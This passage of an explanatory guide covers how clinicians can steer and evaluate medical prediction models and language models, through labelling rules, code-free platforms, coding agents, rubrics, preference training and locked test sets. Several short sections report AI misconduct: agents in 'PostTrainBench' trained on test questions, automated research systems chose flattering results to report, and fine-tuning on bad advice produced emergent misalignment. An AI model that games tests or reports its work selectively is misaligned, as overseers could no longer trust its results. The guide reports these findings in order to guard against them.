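3. If the patient received an antipsychotic and has no psychiatric diagnosis, vote "delirium".

Here is how the rules would label five invented admissions by majority vote:

| Admission | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Majority |
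|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Delirium | Abstains | Delirium | Delirium |
| M | Abstains | Not delirium | Abstains | Not delirium |
| N | Delirium | Not delirium | Abstains | Tie |
| O | Delirium | Not delirium | Delirium | Delirium |
| P | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | No label |

A majority vote treats all rules as equally reliable. To weight them by accuracy, the geriatrician could label 200 admissions by hand and check how often each rule is right when it votes. Suppose the three rules are right 70%, 90% and 75% of the time. A common formula, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), gives them weights of 0.85, 2.20 and 1.10. For admission O, the two votes for delirium now add up to 1.95, less than the 2.20 against, so the label changes to "not delirium". The tie in admission N also becomes "not delirium".

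The formula assumes that the rules' errors are independent. Those of rules 1 and 3 probably aren't, because an agitated patient without delirium may prompt both a note about confusion and a sedating drug. The software would then count the same error twice.

A single faulty rule can mislabel thousands of patients. Rule 1 as written would also label a note containing "not confused" as delirium. The geriatrician should read a sample of the records that each rule labels and some that no rule labels. The data scientist should consider leaving antipsychotic orders out of the model's variables, because otherwise the model may partly learn to repeat rule 3. People who have read the records should label the test set, because testing against the rules' own labels would only measure how well the model reproduces them.

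### Giving feedback to an AI agent, round by round

An AI agent can do much of the work of finding variables in clinical notes. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), an agent read notes and proposed variables in the form of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had lost consciousness. A language model answered the questions for each patient, and a simple formula combined the answers into a risk estimate. After each round, clinicians and data scientists reviewed the questions and changed the agent's instructions, the data or the code.

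A team at the University of California, San Francisco, built a model to identify brain injuries in children who came to the emergency department after a blow to the head. The team started with 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, and limited the model to five questions.

| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | The model used "brain bleed", which doctors usually know only after a scan | Removed children who already had scan results |
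| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score for consciousness raised the predicted risk | Accepted only questions whose effect matched a language model's clinical expectations |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUC was 0.93 at one hospital site but 0.71 at the other | Gave both sites equal weight in training |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUC was 0.93 and 0.80 at the two sites | Stopped |

The first round had the highest AUC because of leakage. Many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes, and removing children with earlier scan results cut the number of cases from 400 to 304. An automated process that selected the highest-scoring model would have chosen the one from the first round.

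The change after the second round is more questionable. If a normal consciousness score seems to raise the risk, something may be wrong with how the team selected its patients. Forcing the model to match expectations hides that clue, so a team should look for the cause first.

A second team predicted kidney injury after general surgery. The agent's first set of questions covered only patient characteristics because the instructions mentioned nothing else. The team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Adding this and the clinician's other suggestions raised AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. More precise definitions and questions about medication raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, AUC was 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76 over the three rounds, so the last round brought no gain. An established risk score reached 0.67 on the same patients.

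Feng and colleagues did not run the agent for the same number of rounds without feedback, so some of the gains might have come from extra attempts. The teams could also see results on held-out patients between rounds, which may have influenced their choices. The later kidney patients provide a cleaner test, because the team assembled that dataset separately.

The teams spent about one to two hours on review in each round. The clinicians steered these models without programming, but they had help building them. Each team had only one clinician, supported by a data analyst and two or three data scientists, who turned the feedback into instructions and code.

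Another study suggests that an agent may sometimes find good variables without clinicians. Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, predicted whether prostate cancer would return within five years. Oncologists and data scientists met regularly for over a year to choose variables and extract them from patients' notes. Their model had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.761 when a system of AI agents did this work alone. However, the cancer returned in only 11 of the 147 patients, far too few to show that the two methods are equally good. The agents also had some clinical guidance, because the researchers used what they learned from the oncologists to design the agents' workflow.

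### Telling odd numbers from even ones

In *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, Jungo and Hewer (2023), from the Institute of Pathology in Bern, tested two code-free platforms, Google AutoML and Microsoft Custom Vision. They used the platforms to build models from microscope images of brain tissue, and the platforms reported the models' accuracy.

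The platforms did well on real diagnostic tasks. By their own measurements, they were 98.4% (Google) and 96.9% (Microsoft) accurate at distinguishing gliomas, which start in the brain, from tumours that had spread there from elsewhere. When Jungo and Hewer tested the models on images from new patients, the models still classified 95% to 98% of each type correctly.

They then gave the platforms an impossible task. They labelled 500 images of the same type of tumour, from 51 cases, by whether the case's accession number (the laboratory's serial number) was odd or even. This can't be determined from the tissue, so a model should be right about half the time, but Google's platform reported 80.8% and Microsoft's 78%.

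On images from new cases, the models performed at chance level:

| | Accuracy reported by the platform | New odd cases correct | New even cases correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 80.8% | 82% | 34% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 78% | 88% | 6% | 47% |

Both models labelled most new images "odd", whatever the number. Their average certainty was over 70%, so the certainty scores did not reveal the errors.

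The platforms had tested the models on images from the same cases they had trained on. Each case supplied about ten images, and images from one tumour resemble each other in colour, staining and cell shape. If eight images from case 17 are in the training set with the label "odd", a model can learn to recognise case 17 and label the other two images correctly without learning anything about odd numbers. When software splits images at random, nearly every test image has others from the same case in the training set.

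A second control experiment supports this explanation. Jungo and Hewer split the images from each of 67 cases evenly between two classes, so recognizing the case no longer helped. The reported accuracy fell to about 45% on both platforms.

The same thing can happen with a real diagnosis. If all ten images from a patient have the label "cancer", the model can score well by recognizing the patient. Putting all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set prevents this. Clinicians can also repeat the control on their own data by tossing a coin for each patient, labelling all of that patient's images "heads" or "tails", and training a model. If the platform reports an accuracy well above 50%, its test set probably isn't independent of the training set.

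### Two eye studies from 2026

Papilledema is a swelling of the optic disc caused by raised pressure in the skull, and deposits called drusen can resemble it. In *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, Shenoy, Samra and colleagues (2026) correctly kept each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, never both. The Leicester team chose three platforms because they let users decide which images go into the test set. Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, split their data by image instead of by patient.

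| | Papilledema | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 813, from 289 patients | 9,540, number of patients not given |
| Split | By patient | By image |
| Main result | AUC of 0.90 for papilledema on the best platform | Precision and sensitivity of 92.5% |
| Test on data from elsewhere | None | None |

The glaucoma result looks better but is harder to trust. Bachir and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of the same person, including the left and right eye, may have been in both the training and test sets. The model may still have learned something about glaucoma. The overlap probably had a smaller effect than in the accession-number experiment because there were fewer images per patient, but nobody can tell how much of the 92.5% it accounts for.

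Half of the glaucoma photographs also showed eyes that needed a referral. In a screening programme where only 5% of eyes needed a referral, fewer than half of the eyes the model flagged would need one.

The papilledema study shows that the choice of platform can change how a model behaves. With the same images and labels, Amazon's model detected 92% of severe cases, but only 69% of the cases it classified as severe were actually severe. Medic Mind's model detected 65% of severe cases, with no false positives. A team that tried only one platform might not realize that a different balance between missed cases and false positives was possible. The work wasn't entirely code-free, since the team used a Python package to convert the images and a custom script to evaluate the models.

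Even a carefully built model can be much less accurate on data from elsewhere. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes a code-free model that predicted a person's sex from photographs of the retina. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, while that of a model for diabetic eye disease stayed at 97%. Neither 2026 study can show which outcome to expect.

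The algorithms in code-free platforms seem to be less of a problem than the data and the tests. In *Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases* (Touma, Ait Hammou and colleagues, 2024), an ophthalmology trainee without coding experience and an AI expert each built models from the same 1,173 retinal scans. On video scans, the trainee's model was 94.1% accurate and the expert's 96.7%, a difference of about three scans in a test set of 118. On still images, they were about equally accurate.

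### Building a model with a coding agent

Coding agents give clinicians more freedom than code-free platforms because the agents can write new code for unusual requests. Zhao and colleagues tried their prototype on 12 tasks. In the most informative one, a clinician wanted a model to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays but suspected that it would rely on chest drains, the shortcut described earlier.

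The dataset did not record which patients had drains. The agent suggested training a separate model on a small public dataset to detect drains, and the clinician approved. The agent then used the detections to rebalance the training images and discourage the main model from relying on drains. A measure of the main model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On drain-free X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya, its AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898.

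The clinician raised the suspicion, and the agent supplied the technical solution. But the final model was far from ready for use, since it detected only about 60% of pneumothoraces at its default setting. According to the agent's user guide, missing a pneumothorax is worse than a false alarm, which would be a reason to choose a more sensitive setting.

The agent also corrected some of the clinicians' requests. One clinician wanted a model to outline the pelvic bones, but the dataset contained outlines of only the femoral heads, so the agent proposed a narrower task. Six clinicians tried the system. All six found communication efficient, and three said the models would need extensive outside testing before clinical use. The study did not compare the agent with a conventional development team.

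Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, predicted which of 2,604 older patients would die within a year of hip-fracture surgery. Code written by ChatGPT-o3, which the researchers ran without changes, produced a model with an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.846 for the best model built by hand. However, the researchers had designed the prompt to reproduce their own method, and the data were already in good order. A clinician who asked only for "a model that predicts death after hip surgery" might get a much worse result.

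Agents can also introduce leakage themselves. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that code written by agents often combines the training and test data before filling in missing values. If the software replaces a missing BMI with the average for all patients, the test patients influence the training data. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to improve language models, some agents trained the models on the test questions. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by giving the agent no access to the test set, which is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

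The final report may not reveal such problems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research on their own. Neither system trained on the test data, but both favoured experiments with good test results when choosing what to report. An AI auditor given only the finished papers identified flawed research with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When it was also given the code and logs, it reached 74%. A clinician who builds a model with an agent should therefore save the code and logs and have a data scientist review them.

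### Choosing a route

A code-free platform suits a clinician who wants to find out whether a set of images contains enough information to answer a question. A first model takes a few hours and costs little. If it works on new patients, she has a good reason to ask for a data scientist's time. The platform should let her split the data by patient.

Building a model from hospital records requires a data scientist from the start. The records contain hundreds of variables that become available at different times, and a platform that receives them as a single table can't identify which ones arrive too late for the model to use. Clinicians are just as necessary, because they can recognize that a "brain bleed" reveals the result of a scan. Labelling rules are worth the effort when a hospital has thousands of unlabelled records and staff describe the condition in fairly predictable words.

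A coding agent makes most sense for a clinician who can get a data scientist's help for a few hours but not for months. The clinician can specify the task and look for shortcuts while the agent writes the code. The data scientist should set aside the test patients before the agent starts, read the code, and run the final test (see "Testing whether the change made the model better").

How much engineering help clinicians need also depends on the harm the software could cause. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) proposes four levels of risk for software that clinicians create with AI without reading the code. Clinicians could make a personal study aid alone, but they would need an engineering partner for any tool that handles identifiable patient data. For software that directly informs treatment, clinicians would describe what they need, and engineers would write and validate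 the code. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice, but its strictest rule fits the evidence on leakage, since a clinician who can't read the code has little chance of noticing that it mixes training and test patients. Before using a home-made model in patient care, a hospital must also find out whether the law treats it as a medical device.

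## Steering a language model with instructions, examples and rubrics

A hospital can correct the patient records used to train a model that predicts diabetes or delirium. A language model that drafts discharge summaries has already been trained by its developer on a huge amount of text that the hospital never sees, so clinicians can't fix a wrong label. Its summaries are also harder to grade, because there are many acceptable ways to summarize a hospital stay, and one summary can get the diagnosis right but a dose wrong.

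Clinicians can still influence the model through what they add to it. The table starts with the means that has the smallest reach.

| Means | What clinicians supply | Who else has to help | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | A written request, perhaps with a few sample answers | Often nobody | Restore the old prompt |
| Document collection | Approved guidelines and protocols | An engineer, to set up the search | Remove the document |
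| Rubric | Criteria and their weights | An engineer, to run the automatic grader | Restore the old weights, and the old model if developers trained on the scores |
| Preference pairs | Choices between two answers, often thousands | An engineer, to train the model | Return to the earlier model |
| Fine-tuning on model answers | Hundreds or thousands of good answers | An engineer, to train the model | Return to the earlier model |

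Instructions and documents don't change the model itself. They affect only the answers that use them, which makes them the safest place to start.

The software may not offer all of these options. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated a drafting tool at a Dutch academic hospital in 2025. The vendor of the hospital's record system had chosen the model, and the researchers could not configure or replace it. Before buying such a tool, a hospital should ask what its clinicians may change and whether the vendor will warn them before switching models.

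### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes. It contains the instructions, the patient's notes and sometimes a few sample answers. A new instruction takes effect with the next answer, without retraining.

Clinicians can write prompts without technical help. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative medicine, residents wrote their own base prompts for software that drafts notes from conversations with patients. The prompts described the organization, content and style of the department's standard consultation note. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched in 2026, lets users save such instructions as templates for recurring work like referral letters.

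A new prompt can improve one quality of the answers and harm another. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* compared two ways of having GPT-4o rewrite 20 cardiology summaries for patients, either all at once or section by section. Twelve experts gave each version 60 ratings in total. They agreed more often that the section-by-section summaries were complete (92% of ratings versus 78%), but less often that they were correct (80% versus 85%). The difference in correctness is only three ratings and may be chance, but a team that checked only for completeness would have missed it.

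The effects of a new instruction are also hard to predict. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 people with experience of automatic evaluation try to improve a language model's scores for patients, essays, products or résumés. The participants described in a chat the changes they wanted, and the software rewrote the prompt and rescored every record. One participant wanted to change a few scores, but the model rescored all the records. Another got different scores from the same prompt.

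The team then built Attune, a tool that gives experts firmer control over scoring. A language model compares records in pairs and explains each judgment, and Attune turns the explanations into criteria such as "altered mental state". An optimization program then finds the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. If an expert sets a patient's score or edits a rule, the program must apply the change, whereas a language model may not follow an instruction in a prompt.

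The researchers tested Attune on 86 simulated disaster victims, whose injuries clinicians had rated from 1 to 4. They compared it with software that improves prompts automatically, and gave both the same feedback:

| Feedback | Correct scores with improved prompt | Correct scores with Attune |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% |
| One example for each score | 46% | 63% |
| Share of patients who should get each score | 44% | 58% |
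| Written triage rules | 78% | 86% |

With both methods, written rules helped far more than examples. For Attune, the examples added only three percentage points. The four example patients make up almost 5% of the records, so if the results include them, the examples may not have improved Attune's scoring of any other patient.

Eight experts then tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Only two worked in healthcare, an emergency surgeon and a compliance specialist. The others came from law, education and AI evaluation. On average, the eight rated both the quality of the scores and their feeling of control 4 out of 5. The surgeon added age as a criterion because blood loss is more dangerous in children, and also wanted more deeply nested rules because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury.

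All eight used Attune, so the study doesn't show that they would have done worse with an ordinary prompt. It suggests that clinicians can work with explicit criteria when they can see which patients each criterion affects.

### A chosen collection of documents

A model's training data may lack a hospital's antibiotic policy or contain an old version. Software can search a collection of documents for passages that match the question and add them to the prompt. Clinicians decide which documents belong in the collection and which one takes precedence if two conflict. Removing an outdated guideline from the collection keeps it out of later prompts, but the model may still give similar advice based on its training.

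When an answer is wrong, the clinician should first look at the passages the search found. If the right passage is missing, rewriting the instructions won't help. The engineer has to fix the search, or the clinician has to add the missing document.

ChatGPT for Clinicians searches millions of peer-reviewed sources. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 with this product and 48.1 without it on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. Search may not explain the whole difference, because the product differs from the plain model in other ways too, and OpenAI built both the product and the test. The result is also weak evidence about a small collection chosen by a hospital's own staff, where one outdated protocol could do more damage.

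### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. A person or another language model, called the grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the usual formula:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Negative points penalize errors. For a single answer, many systems count a result below 0 as 0.

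Suppose a woman leaves hospital after treatment for heart failure. Her doctors have raised her daily dose of furosemide from 40 to 80 mg, and her GP should check her kidney function in a week. Two prompts produce two summaries of her record. Summary A is complete but long, and it includes a claim that she lives with her daughter, which is not in the record. Summary B is short and accurate but omits the kidney test.

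| Criterion | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the reason for admission and the diagnosis | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists each medication change with the new dose | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the GP which tests to repeat, and when | +6 | Yes | No |
| Is no longer than 200 words | +3 | No | Yes |
| Makes a statement the record doesn't support | −2 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **17** | **16** |

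The positive points add up to 22, so A scores 77% and B scores 73%. If the clinicians raise the penalty for unsupported statements from 2 points to 6, A's total falls to 13 and its score to 59%, which is lower than B's even though neither summary has changed.

The summaries tie when the penalty for an invented statement is 3, so the clinicians have to decide whether it should be higher. A missing kidney test could harm the patient, but so could a false belief that somebody at home is looking after her. If the hospital uses the scores to choose between the two prompts, the penalty determines what kind of summary later patients get.

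### How physicians wrote and applied the large rubrics

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for each one. Some criteria apply to a single conversation and others to many.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases.

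The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were 55% to 75% on HealthBench's own measure. These figures are lower than the raw agreement of 77.5%, presumably because the measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

Few of the differences in scores came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A hospital that wants more consistent scores should therefore give its reviewers the full case before it looks for stricter reviewers. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so reviewers will still disagree often even when they have the full case.

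Later benchmarks changed the design. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians question a model (*InclusionMed*, 2026). At least three physicians reviewed each case over three phases (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). About a third of the cases come from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7, lower than GPT-5.4's, even though the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit, so a model can't earn credit by meeting only a few easy ones.

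Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, using a procedure that would also suit a hospital adapting a rubric. A language model drafted changes to the criteria and cited Japanese sources. A specialist accepted, revised or deleted each change, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The model's drafts did not change the criteria's weights, and a specialist had to decide whether to change them. When two physicians independently judged a model's answers, they agreed on 75.6% of the judgments (kappa 0.51).

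The adaptation affected individual verdicts more than overall scores. A plain translation ranked 18 models in much the same order as the adapted version. But the grader reached a different verdict on 17.7% of the criteria that the team had changed, compared with 7.3% when it simply graded again. One translated criterion, for example, would have penalized a correct statement about the ingredients of a Japanese cough syrup. A hospital should check a borrowed rubric for local drugs, referral routes and emergency numbers, even if the total scores look plausible.

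### Errors that a rubric misses

In the discharge example, a summary that gave the new furosemide dose as 800 mg could still earn all 8 points for listing the medication change. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss such errors. They took model answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, inserted one clinical error into each and scored both versions with the original rubric.

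The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the original answer and the faulty one. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.60 on HealthBench and close to the 0.5 expected by chance on HealthBench Professional. The errors that the rubrics missed most often included wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the inserted error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

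Rubrics worked better when a criterion included the specific fact the error had changed. The clinicians in the example could replace "lists each medication change with the new dose" with "states that the new dose of furosemide is 80 mg daily". But someone then has to write new criteria for every patient, and nobody can anticipate every false statement.

Farrow and colleagues also tried searching for evidence on each claim in an answer. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this check caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, some of which may have been wrong. A hospital could use such a check to choose which answers a clinician reads, but it flags too many answers to be used to reject them automatically.

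Developers can also train a model to raise its rubric score, but anything the rubric omits is then also missing from the training. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for decisions during a hospital stay. A language model that could see what later happened to each patient wrote the rubrics, and four physicians checked the method. Rubric training raised a small model's score from 75.3% to 78.0%, and blending the trained model with the original raised it to 84.9%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.

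The test used the same kind of rubric as the training, so it favoured the trained model. The trained model's answers were about 8,300 characters long, almost three times as long as GPT-5's. The researchers think the rubrics led it to list every clinical step. A ward that wants short summaries should therefore include length in the rubric before training.

### Preference pairs and model answers

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers teaches it to imitate them. If the answers always end with a list of pending tests, the model learns to add one. Training on preference pairs instead shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a model that learned from such pairs to stop mentioning earlier scans that didn't exist.

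The most common method for learning from pairs is direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write it than before this training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the engineer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

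The formula compares whole answers and doesn't capture why the expert preferred one. If the summary with the correct dose is also more polite, the model may learn to be polite. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found this problem in models that interpret medical images. Training put little weight on the medical phrases and rewarded style, so the models got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones while their clinical accuracy stalled. Clinicians can reduce this risk by supplying pairs that differ only in the fault they want to correct.

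Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared the two kinds of training on two small open models. They first fine-tuned each model on good answers and then trained it further on preference pairs. These are the results for Llama3, the newer of the two:

| Task | Training examples | Before training | After model answers | After preference pairs as well |
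|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing urinary tract infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Answering medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarizing discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Model answers were enough for urinary tract infections, where the rule was simply white blood cells in the urine plus urinary symptoms. Preference pairs helped with the less clear-cut tasks, though the other model, Mistral, got no better at judging urgency. Training on preference pairs also took two to four times as much computing time.

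The summarization result is the least convincing. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the results, so the models may have scored higher partly because they had learned to write like the grader. One physician supplied all the labels for the patient messages, and the researchers left out ambiguous messages, which a clinic would most want help with.

The study also shows that preference pairs don't always require physicians to compare answers. For the exam questions, the researchers paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. A hospital with labelled cases could do the same and save its experts' time for tasks such as summaries, which have no answer key.

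### Learning from clinicians' edits

When doctors correct an AI-drafted note, the draft and their presumably better version form a preference pair, with no extra work. But their edits often draw on information the model didn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 edited notes from an AI documentation product and estimated that more than 45% contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support, such as a recent lab result. A model trained on these edits may learn to make up lab results.

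Real edits are not publicly available, so the researchers simulated them. They had three small models draft summaries of 5,821 hospital stays and had GPT-5.5 edit the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more similar to the clinicians' but less accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale, and the other two models also became less accurate.

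The researchers then used software to undo the edits that the patient's earlier notes did not support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten stays. For eight, they found that the notes supported the untrained model's summary better than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on the remaining edits matched or beat the untrained model for nine of the ten.

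For one model's drafts, the filter agreed with clinicians in 78% of cases on whether the notes supported an edit. It was much worse at recognizing edits that reflected one clinician's personal style, where it agreed with the clinicians in 13 of 25 cases.

Clinicians also edit drafts for reasons that have little to do with their quality. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, said they changed drafts to reduce legal risk and meet billing rules, as well as to correct errors. A hospital that wants to learn from edits should ask clinicians to explain at least a sample of them. If doctors keep adding lab results, the best remedy is to give the model access to those results, which doesn't require training the model.

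Evidence from hospitals is still limited. Nagar and colleagues' system has drafted notes at a public hospital for more than six months and now produces thousands a day. It summarizes the record for the descriptive parts of a note and drafts parts that need clinical reasoning, within a scope that physicians defined. Heavy use shows that the system fits into the hospital's work, but not that the physicians' input improved the notes. No controlled hospital trial seems to have tested yet whether clinicians' own prompts or edits improve such a tool.

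### When a narrow change spreads

A prompt for discharge summaries affects only the conversations that use it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so training on one subject can alter its answers on others.

Training a model on bad answers in one field can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment with 6,000 generated questions in each of several fields, including health, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on the wrong answers also gave harmful responses to unrelated questions. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones and are easier to miss, so skimming training data is not a reliable way to check it.

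The incorrect content seems to cause the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same data don't have a comparable effect. A model's good behaviour before fine-tuning offers little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after training on bad advice, including one that had behaved much better than the others at the start.

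Other follow-ups are more encouraging. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early usually prevented the misbehavior and kept over 90% of task performance. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models showed a significant effect. The models' small size may also have helped.

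These experiments used data full of wrong advice, so they don't show what a few mistakes among thousands of good answers would do. Still, the precautions take little effort. A second clinician can check the training answers, and the engineer can mix in ordinary conversations and save several versions during training. The team should then ask each version questions unrelated to the task.

### What clinicians can judge by reading

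A clinician with the patient's record can judge a single answer better than any automatic grader. She can see that a dose is wrong or that the answer would leave the GP unaware of a blood test. She needs the record because an invented statement about the patient's daughter looks as plausible as a true one.

Reading a few answers can't show how common an error is. The Decoder reports that doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they did not. At this error rate, a clinician who reads 50 answers has only an 18% chance of seeing any that are unsafe or inaccurate.

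| By reading answers | Only by systematic testing |
|---|---|
| Whether this summary gives the right dose | How often summaries give a wrong dose |
| Whether it leaves out a pending test | Whether that happens more often to patients with long or complicated stays |
| Whether the tone and length suit the reader | Whether the model gives the same advice when asked twice |
| Whether a cited guideline supports the advice | Whether a new prompt is better than the old one across many patients |
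| Whether a training example is correct | Whether training changed answers on other subjects |

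## Testing whether the change made the model better

After clinicians correct labels, edit records or rewrite a prompt, the hospital needs to know whether the model makes fewer harmful errors. The best test is to run the old and new versions on the same patients, using only patients whose data played no part in the change. If the test set is small and the hospital makes repeated attempts, a useless change can easily look like an improvement. Overall accuracy can also rise even though the change harms one group of patients.

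### Deciding what counts as better

Before anyone edits the data, the team should write down what the model is for, which errors do the most harm and how large a gain would be worth having. If the team decides this after seeing the results, it can nearly always find some measure that improved.

Accuracy treats a missed case of diabetes and an unnecessary blood test as equally bad. Net benefit lets clinicians weight them differently:

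net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / all patients

True positives are patients the model flags who have the disease, and false positives are patients it flags who don't. If doctors would accept four unnecessary blood tests to find one more woman with diabetes, w is 1/4. That means testing every woman whose risk is at least 20%, because at a risk of 20% there are four women without diabetes for each one with it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise asking clinicians and patient groups where to set this threshold.

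*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) reviews 32 measures. It recommends reporting net benefit together with AUC, a calibration plot (explained below) and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the disease. F1, the main measure in the delirium study, was the only one to fail both of the review's criteria, because a model that gives the correct risks doesn't necessarily get the best F1, and F1 doesn't properly account for the consequences of different errors.

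### Locking the test set

A data scientist should set aside the test patients' records before the clinicians start, and use them only after the clinicians have chosen a final version. Until then, the clinicians should not see these records or the model's score on them. They can track their progress on a separate practice set taken from the training data.

In medical journals, "validation data" usually means data for testing a finished model, while computer scientists usually mean data for tuning a model (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025, *PROBAST+AI*). A hospital told that a model did well in validation should ask which kind of data was used.

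Before the EXMOS study, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared six algorithms by their accuracy on the test set, and participants then tried to raise accuracy on that same set. The test set therefore served as a validation set, and the paper reports no further check on unused patient data.

Experts should correct the test labels without seeing either model's predictions. The data scientist should then lock the test set and log every use of it. If the new model fails and the clinicians go back to work on the data, they have already learned something from the locked patients, so the next final test needs new patients.

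*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that can check many successive models on the same test set without overfitting to it. Methods like this add random noise to the results, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains. With only a few hundred patients, the noise would probably hide the small gains a clinical team is looking for.

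### Comparing both models on the same patients

The main text of the steering papers doesn't give the size of the test set. Suppose it was a fifth of the 768 Pima records, or 154 women. If these women are a random sample of the patients the model will serve, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 154) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The standard error is the typical variation from one such sample to another. The true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 86%.

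A comparison on the same patients is more precise than this, because both models find mostly the same patients easy or hard. Here is an invented result:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 119 | 4 |
| **Old model wrong** | 11 | 20 |

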